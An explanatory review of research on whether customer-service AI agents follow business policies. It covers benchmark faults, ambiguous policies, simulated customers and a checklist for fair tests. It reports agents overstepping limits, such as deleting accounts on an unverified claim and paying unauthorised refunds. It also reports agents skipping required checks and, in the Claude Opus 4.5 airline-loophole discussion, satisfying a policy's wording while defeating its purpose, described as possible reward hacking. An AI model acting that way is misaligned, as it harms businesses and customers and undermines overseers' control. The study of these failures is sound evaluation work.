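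Some of the wrong answers resemble the failures described earlier. Mistral Small gave a customer a distance of about 1.5 miles between a hotel and a restaurant without calculating it. Their coordinates put them about 600 metres apart. Qwen3 30B responded that it had "successfully calculated and processed" the cost of some train tickets, but gave no figure.

On the stand-alone exercises, the models usually wrote out their work at length. In conversation, they wrote shorter replies and often gave the answer before any explanation. Reasoning models work through a problem separately before they reply. Kartáč and colleagues considered them the obvious remedy, but too slow and expensive for live conversation. Many current agents use such models, so the effect may be smaller for those agents.

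### Pressure from the customer

Customers who insist can push an agent past a required step, as SOPBench's persistent customers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effect was much weaker in the outage scenario. The single agent with all the tools passed 22 of 30 runs when the customer only had to receive the first offer, and 20 when the customer declined that offer and asked for a refund. The agent that loaded tools by role passed 19 in both cases.

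Customers who make false claims are more likely to get an agent to break policy than customers who are impatient. Kang and colleagues used simulated airline customers who invented reasons why they qualified for a forbidden change. GPT-5.4 made the change in 20% of 80 conversations, accepting the customer's word when it should have relied on the records. The rate fell to about 9% with a second program that accepted facts about eligibility only when the airline's own software confirmed them.

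Agents also give in to pressure more often when they have no clear rule. In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a user urgently asks a support agent to delete some accounts and claims that a manager has verbally approved it. A single agent with every tool and only general instructions went ahead with the deletion in 23 of 60 runs, and GPT-5.5 behaved safely in only 4 of its 10 runs. When specialist agents had written instructions for their own area, a deletion went through in 3 of 60 runs, and GPT-5.5 behaved safely every time.

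### Eagerness to finish

Agents may also skip steps because they are too keen to give customers what they want. For example, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund, which was above the support team's $500 limit, so the agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. In 4 of 10 runs with a specialist support agent, Opus 4.7 paid out $500, although the customer had not agreed to a partial refund.

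Agents may also skip a check because they think they already know the answer. Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench's procedures to name the command for each step and give exact thresholds for decisions. With the new text, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers reached without running most of the expected commands also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They attribute this increase to the clearer text, which let the model infer the answer without running the checks. Similarly, if a hotel's policy says that only gold members qualify for late checkout, an agent might believe a guest who mentions a gold card and never open the account.

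Much of the other evidence does not fit eagerness as the main cause. If it did, the outage agents that failed to record the credit should mostly have rushed to the refund, and they did not. Vasudevan and colleagues found that runs in which an agent broke a rule took more steps, on average, than runs that followed the rules. When a customer reported suspicious charges, the single agent with all the tools looked up the account and ran a fraud check before deciding what to do in all 60 of Stettler and colleagues' runs. That order is obviously sensible, whereas offering an extension before a credit is just one company's preference. Eagerness probably explains some guesses and early payments, but it explains forgotten offers poorly. No experiment described here varied eagerness directly.

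### Losing track of the procedure

The best evidence on why agents skip steps comes from attempts to fix the problem. Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide, a system that turns a written policy into a workflow, which is a graph of steps much like the one for the hotel and the taxi. Each time the customer writes, a second copy of the model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent has not completed, and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary code stores the agent's place in the workflow between turns. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system intercepts the command once and sends a correction.

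With GPT-5.4 in both roles, PolicyGuide raised the share of telephone tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 0.19 to 0.61. The gain was smaller on airline tasks (0.46 to 0.62) and negligible on retail tasks (0.60 to 0.61). PolicyGuide helped most where the policy had the most ordered sequences of steps.

This suggests that agents lose their place in the procedure. But the workflow might have helped just by stating the policy more clearly, or the second model might have helped just by reminding the agent. Kang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using 40 of the telephone tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all four attempts.

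| Set-up | All 40 tasks | The 19 tasks that required a change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Agent with the workflow in its instructions | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Second model with the prose policy | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Second model with the workflow | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the last column, 0.05 means one task and 0.68 means 13. Giving the agent the workflow barely helped, so unclear wording was not the main obstacle. Reminders from a second model that had only the prose policy barely helped either. The large gain came from adding a model whose only job was to find the current position on an explicit map. That model was also GPT-5.4, so the agent's model could evidently work out the next step, but it didn't do so reliably while also talking to the customer and choosing commands.

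The unaided agent did surprisingly poorly, however, passing 38% of single attempts on the full set of 114 telephone tasks. The leading models now pass about 99%. This agent may have done little reasoning before each reply. A stronger agent may keep track of the required steps without help, leaving PolicyGuide much less to fix. The second model also cost about $0.40 per conversation, which a restaurant might not want to spend on a small booking.

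Results from PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *POLICYGUARD*), indirectly support the explanation. PolicyGuard has a second model read the conversation only when the agent is about to change a record. It raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On telephone tasks, GPT-5.4's share rose only from 19% to 20%. Many steps in a telephone procedure are questions and instructions that change no records, so the agent may already have skipped several of them by the time the second model reads the conversation.

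The results for specialist agents in the outage scenario fit the same explanation. With the same models and policy, the pass rate fell from 20 of 30 to 9 of 30 when the coordinator handed parts of the conversation to separate agents. Agents can lose the record of what the customer has already been offered at each handover. Handovers also accounted for all seven failures by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Schabert and Peters' results are harder to reconcile with it. An agent shown one step at a time doesn't have to keep track of its place, and by the lenient measure this helped every model. But by the strict measure, which requires every expected command, the share of complete runs fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters warn that the strict measure depends heavily on how one infers the expected commands. It is also possible that strong models have little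 trouble keeping their place in SOP-Bench, where no customer interrupts. Seeing only one step also reduced success on procedures with many branches, where the agent needed to look ahead.

Training can also reduce the problem. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) studies a Thai debt-collection agent that must, for example, confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt. The paper separates checks whose correct result depends on what the caller said from those whose correct result the procedure dictates. Before training, a model with 9 billion parameters usually interpreted callers correctly but often took the wrong steps, passing 97% to 100% of the first kind of check and only 67% to 71% of the second.

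The researchers then trained the model on 2,506 conversations from 297 artificially varied procedures. After this training, on procedures it had never seen, it passed 93% to 100% of the checks the procedure dictates, and the number of complete scenarios it passed rose from 15 to 40 out of 43. A model three times the size without this training passed 37. The agent could speak only in pre-approved sentences, so it had less to do than a hotel agent that writes its own replies.

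## When the test or the policy is at fault

A recorded failure is the agent's fault only if the test had the right answer, the policy was clear, and the simulated customer asked for the right thing. These conditions often don't hold. When Cuadron and colleagues corrected τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-5's failure rate fell from 55% to 21%.

### Tasks with the wrong answer

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 original airline tasks with known faults, keeps the other 26, and describes four kinds of fault:

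- The answer key contains a plain error, such as the wrong passenger details.
- The answer key breaks the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy does not let the agent cancel.
- The task description is too vague to have one right answer.
- The task involves dates in the past, so the agent cannot do what the customer wants.

An answer key that breaks the policy is the worst of these faults for a compliance test, because it rewards agents for breaking the rules. In one task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In a retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the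 policy requires a different version.

Other keys were too narrow. One customer wanted the second-cheapest flight, and two pairs of flights fit that description, but the key accepted only one pair. In some retail tasks, the policy allowed two reasons for cancelling an order, but the key accepted only one.

Vague instructions were even more common than wrong keys. Cuadron and colleagues found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. For example, a customer might want to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file and the test accepts only one.

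On Princeton's leaderboards, 13 agents average about 44% on all 50 tasks, with scores from 21% to 59%, and about 62% on the 26 clean tasks, with scores from 32% to 83%. If both leaderboards cover the same agents, as seems likely, they averaged about 25% on the 24 faulty tasks. They may have passed some of those tasks by breaking the policy in the way the answer key required.

Removing faulty tasks can also change the test's difficulty, since they may have been harder than the rest. Correcting them gives a fairer comparison. The table shows success rates from two such efforts, one by Cuadron and colleagues and one by Anthropic, which corrected the airline tasks in τ²-bench.

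| Agent | Corrected by | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Share of failures that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70% | 77.4% | 25% |
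| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63% | 77.9% | 40% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first in its group, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had looked equally good, were ten points apart. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that faults had capped scores at roughly 70% in airline and about 92% in retail. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both been at the airline cap.

In each group, the agent with the best corrected score also had the largest share of its failures disappear. This makes sense because an agent that makes few mistakes of its own fails mainly where the test is wrong. A few bad tasks could therefore account for most of today's strongest agents' remaining failures.

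Some of the failures that disappeared were real agent errors. Cuadron and colleagues also gave the simulated customers fuller instructions, which may have made some tasks easier. At least one of their corrections is also questionable. A customer claims that the airline already approved a cancellation by phone, and the corrected answer key has the agent look up the booking and cancel it. This rewards the agent for accepting a claim that most airlines would probably want it to check.

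Barres and colleagues drew on outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and on fixes submitted by Anthropic and others to repair the tasks in τ³-bench. They corrected wrong answers, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring in the airline, retail and telephone-support tasks. Scores on the older versions should therefore be given less weight, particularly for the airline tasks.

### Policies with more than one meaning

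A perfect answer key is impossible if the policy has several reasonable readings. Test designers usually avoid this problem by writing a short, clear policy for the test. Real business policies are often longer and vaguer.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from the ambiguities in Amazon's public return policy. One clause accepts most products for return in "original or unused condition", without defining either term. Another requires tags, hygiene seals and the manufacturer's packaging, but does not specify whether a customer who has lost the box gets a smaller refund or none.

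GPT-4.1 found the ambiguities and two human experts checked them. Another model wrote return requests based on these ambiguities, and the researchers selected 40. They combined each request with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a transfer to a person, or the customer giving up. Every task has at least two defensible outcomes.

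GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B each handled every scenario. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. If each model had picked outcomes at random, in proportion to how often they occurred overall, all four would have agreed about 1.5% of the time and any two about 20% of the time. In a subset of 98 scenarios, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed on 21.1%, barely more than the 20% expected by chance.

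The models were also inconsistent from run to run. When each model handled the same scenario three times, two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, compared with only 34.2% for GPT-5. Two customers with equally worn shoes and no box could easily get different answers from the same agent.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the policy. The simulated customer's messages changed from run to run, and a customer who gives up counts as a separate outcome even though the agent did not choose it. But two annotators also disagreed substantially when they marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks without seeing any model's answer.

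Borkakoty and colleagues then added a fixed rule for each ambiguity and reran 80 scenarios. An LLM judge's average rating for policy adherence rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that clearer policies help, because human raters using the same kind of scale gave identical scores only 23% of the time. The experiment also did not measure whether the models now reached the same outcomes, which would have been more useful for a shop to know.

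Instructions about tone can also determine who gets a refund when the policy leaves a question open. With all four models, agents told to be direct refused returns more often than agents told to be very helpful.

A booking policy can also be ambiguous. A hotel might offer free cancellation "up to 24 hours before arrival" without saying whether arrival means the official check-in time or the hour the guest plans to turn up. An evaluator who assumes one meaning will record violations by agents that assumed the other. Evaluators' own policies can have gaps too. For example, the restaurant prompt in TD-Eval left the booking day off its slot list.

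### A permitted route that nobody planned

Rules that are each clear may still combine to allow something the business did not expect. In the best-known case, mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy. The test expects the agent to refuse changes to basic-economy tickets, but the model often looked for another way to help, especially when customers were in distress, such as one who had to move a flight after a death in the family.

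In its system card for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic describes two routes that it took:

- It cancelled the ticket and made a new booking for the new date, on the grounds that this was not a change.
- It upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin class, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for every class except basic economy. Sometimes it moved the customer back to the cheaper class afterwards.

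The test scored these conversations as failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* defends the upgrade as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. The policy expressly lets holders of basic-economy tickets change cabin if they pay the difference. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy the same way, and their corrected answer key for one task accepts an upgrade followed by a flight change. On this reading, the test wrongly failed the agent for using a solution that the policy allows but the test's designers had missed.

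The system card describes the same behaviour less favourably, as following the letter of the instructions but not their spirit, because the agent reached an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. The announcement also acknowledges that in other settings, finding a clever way around a constraint could count as "reward hacking", or satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

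The two routes should be judged separately. A customer who upgrades to economy and keeps that ticket has paid for the flexibility that economy passengers get, so the airline loses little. But if the agent moves the customer back to basic economy after the change, the ban no longer has any effect. Cancelling and rebooking is acceptable only if the ticket qualifies for cancellation. In the τ-bench example described earlier, it was the expected answer because the customer had booked less than 24 hours before. If the ticket does not qualify, the agent has broken a separate written rule, even if cancelling helps the customer.

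In a follow-up test, Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it ruled out every route to a change, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This is the best evidence about where the fault lies, because the model followed the limit once it was in writing. Anthropic advises businesses to write policies precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it. It also recommends against using the airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policies. Anthropic has an interest in faulting the tasks because its own model lost points on them, but the independent corrections support its view.

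A restaurant could have the same problem with a rule against increasing the size of a party on the day of the booking. If the restaurant also accepts same-day cancellations and new bookings, an agent can cancel a table for four and book one for six. This is harmless if the rule exists to save staff from editing bookings, but not if the kitchen has already bought the food. The agent can't tell which is the case unless the policy includes the reason for the rule.

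### Simulated customers who stray

A simulated customer can also cause a failure by asking for the wrong thing. Sierra checked the conversations for τ²-bench, found that some ended too early and others lacked a constraint, and repaired the simulation. Anthropic later added an instruction to the simulated telephone customer's prompt because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. An early ending can also turn a failure into a pass, as Cao and colleagues' airline transcripts showed.

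Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, measured how often simulated customers stray from long instructions. They wrote 500 travel plans using the MultiWOZ domains. A customer might have to book a hotel, trying Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday until one is free. The customer then tries a list of train departure times in order, and books a taxi if every train is full. The restaurant booking must be an hour after the train arrives, or two hours after the taxi does. Each plan needed 11 to 38 attempts.

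The software followed a script that fixed in advance which bookings would succeed, and the assistant almost never made a mistake, so nearly every deviation came from the simulated customer. A conversation counted as faithful only if the customer made every request in the right order with the right details.

With ordinary instructions, Qwen3 32B followed 25% of the plans faithfully. Two mid-sized models averaged 81%, and DeepSeek V3.1, the largest, reached 85%. The models were less faithful to longer plans. In one conversation, the simulated customer was told to try Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday but skipped to Friday when Monday was full. In another, it gave up on booking a taxi after trying three of the five car models on its list.

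How the assistant worded its replies made a large difference. The table gives the share of plans that Qwen3 235B, a mid-sized model, followed faithfully. The last column shows its results when it kept notes, which are explained below.

| What the assistant's reply contained | Ordinary instructions | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Only which booking had succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Only "success" or "failure" | 72.6% | 93.2% |
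| Everything tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| The latest attempt, plus unrequested alternatives | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| The details of the latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

A reply that repeats the details reminds the simulated customer where it is in its plan, which could distort a policy test. Many service policies require the agent to read a booking back, and an agent that does so may score better partly because it helps the simulated customer follow the plan. A curt agent could lose points for the simulator's mistakes. Real customers might benefit from reminders too, but a test can't separate the two effects unless somebody checks what the simulated customer did.

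Customers who stray also leave rules untested. If the customer gives up on trains too soon, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have followed a rule such as "offer a taxi only when no train is available".

To remedy this, Teja and colleagues have the simulated customer write structured notes before each message. The notes record the current booking, what the customer has tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. This raised the mid-sized models to 94% and DeepSeek to 97%, though the smallest model got worse. The notes have to include the results. When they listed only which options the customer had tried, the model followed 35% of the plans, and in half of the conversations it kept asking for other cars after booking a taxi.

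These rates are probably higher than those in most policy tests, because the instructions averaged about 929 words, far more than a restaurant booking needs, and Teja and colleagues used only open-weight models. They expect the leading models to do better but did not test them. Still, if a customer followed its instructions 85% of the time and every lapse counted against the agent, a perfect agent would score at most 85%.

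### Auditing a test

Reading every task, as Cuadron and colleagues did, is the most direct way to find faults, but it takes a lot of work. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, propose a cheaper first pass, in which an LLM judge examines the tasks before any agent attempts them. The researchers work at IBM. Their method has four measures:

- Whether the expected behaviour fits the customer's request, from 1 to 10.
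- Whether the expected behaviour fits the policy, from 1 to 10. The score falls if the expected behaviour includes an action the policy does not support or leaves out a step it requires.
- How many rules each task puts under strain. A rule is under strain when the customer wants something it forbids, such as a table for twelve at a restaurant that takes parties of up to ten.
- What share of the policy's rules come under strain in at least three tasks.

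If the policy has $N$ rules and $T_k$ is the set of tasks that strain rule $k$, the last measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\big|\{k : |T_k| \geq 3\}\big|}{N}.$$

A test can have hundreds of tasks and still score poorly on this measure if most of its customers ask for things the business allows.

To validate the measures, Koren and colleagues had five models of very different ability write airline and retail tests. The stronger models' tests nearly always scored higher. Scores fell when the researchers swapped the expected behaviour between tasks or judged airline tasks by the retail policy. The judges' scores also agreed moderately to strongly with a person's ratings of 50 tasks, most closely on the number of rules under strain, though one rater is a small sample.

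The researchers then used two judges to audit all 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, which Sierra had already repaired.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the customer's request (1 to 10) | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Fit with the policy (1 to 10) | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Rules under strain per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Share of rules under strain in at least three tasks | 0.31 | 0.46 |

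These scores are about as low as those for the tests that the two weakest models wrote. But the first two measures put τ³-bench at a disadvantage, because its tasks usually record only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, while the judges also look for the steps. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a short answer can score poorly even if it is correct. The two judges also disagree about which kind of fit is worse, so the low scores don't show that the repairs failed.

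The last two rows are more informative. Fifty tasks tested rules only 19 to 30 times in total, and more than half of the rules were tested in fewer than three tasks. In the best generated tests, each task tested an average of 1.5 to 2.3 rules. An agent could therefore do well on the τ³-bench airline tasks without showing that it would enforce most of the policy.

Even full coverage would miss some rules. The judge's instructions generally exclude rules about verifying customers, asking them for information and getting their confirmation, because customers do not normally break those rules. Agents tend to skip these steps, so a test of skipped steps needs a separate count of how many tasks give the agent a chance to skip each one.

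### A checklist for a fair policy test

- Have somebody who did not write the task solve it from the policy alone, and compare the result with the answer key. This would catch the $150 certificate.
- Accept every outcome that the policy allows, including both of two equally cheap flights.
- Make sure that the customer's instructions settle every choice that affects the score, such as which credit card to use, and that the dates are still possible.
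- Show unclear rules to two members of staff. If they disagree about what "unused" means, rewrite the rule or let the agent pass the case to a person.
- State the purpose of any rule that an agent could get around by combining permitted steps, as with the ticket upgrade.
- Check that the simulated customer followed its instructions before counting either a pass or a failure, and try it with both curt and detailed agents.
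- Record the required steps as well as the final outcome, since an answer key that says only "cancellation approved" can't show whether the agent checked anything first.
- Test each rule in at least three tasks where the customer wants something it forbids, and each required step in several tasks where the agent could easily leave it out.
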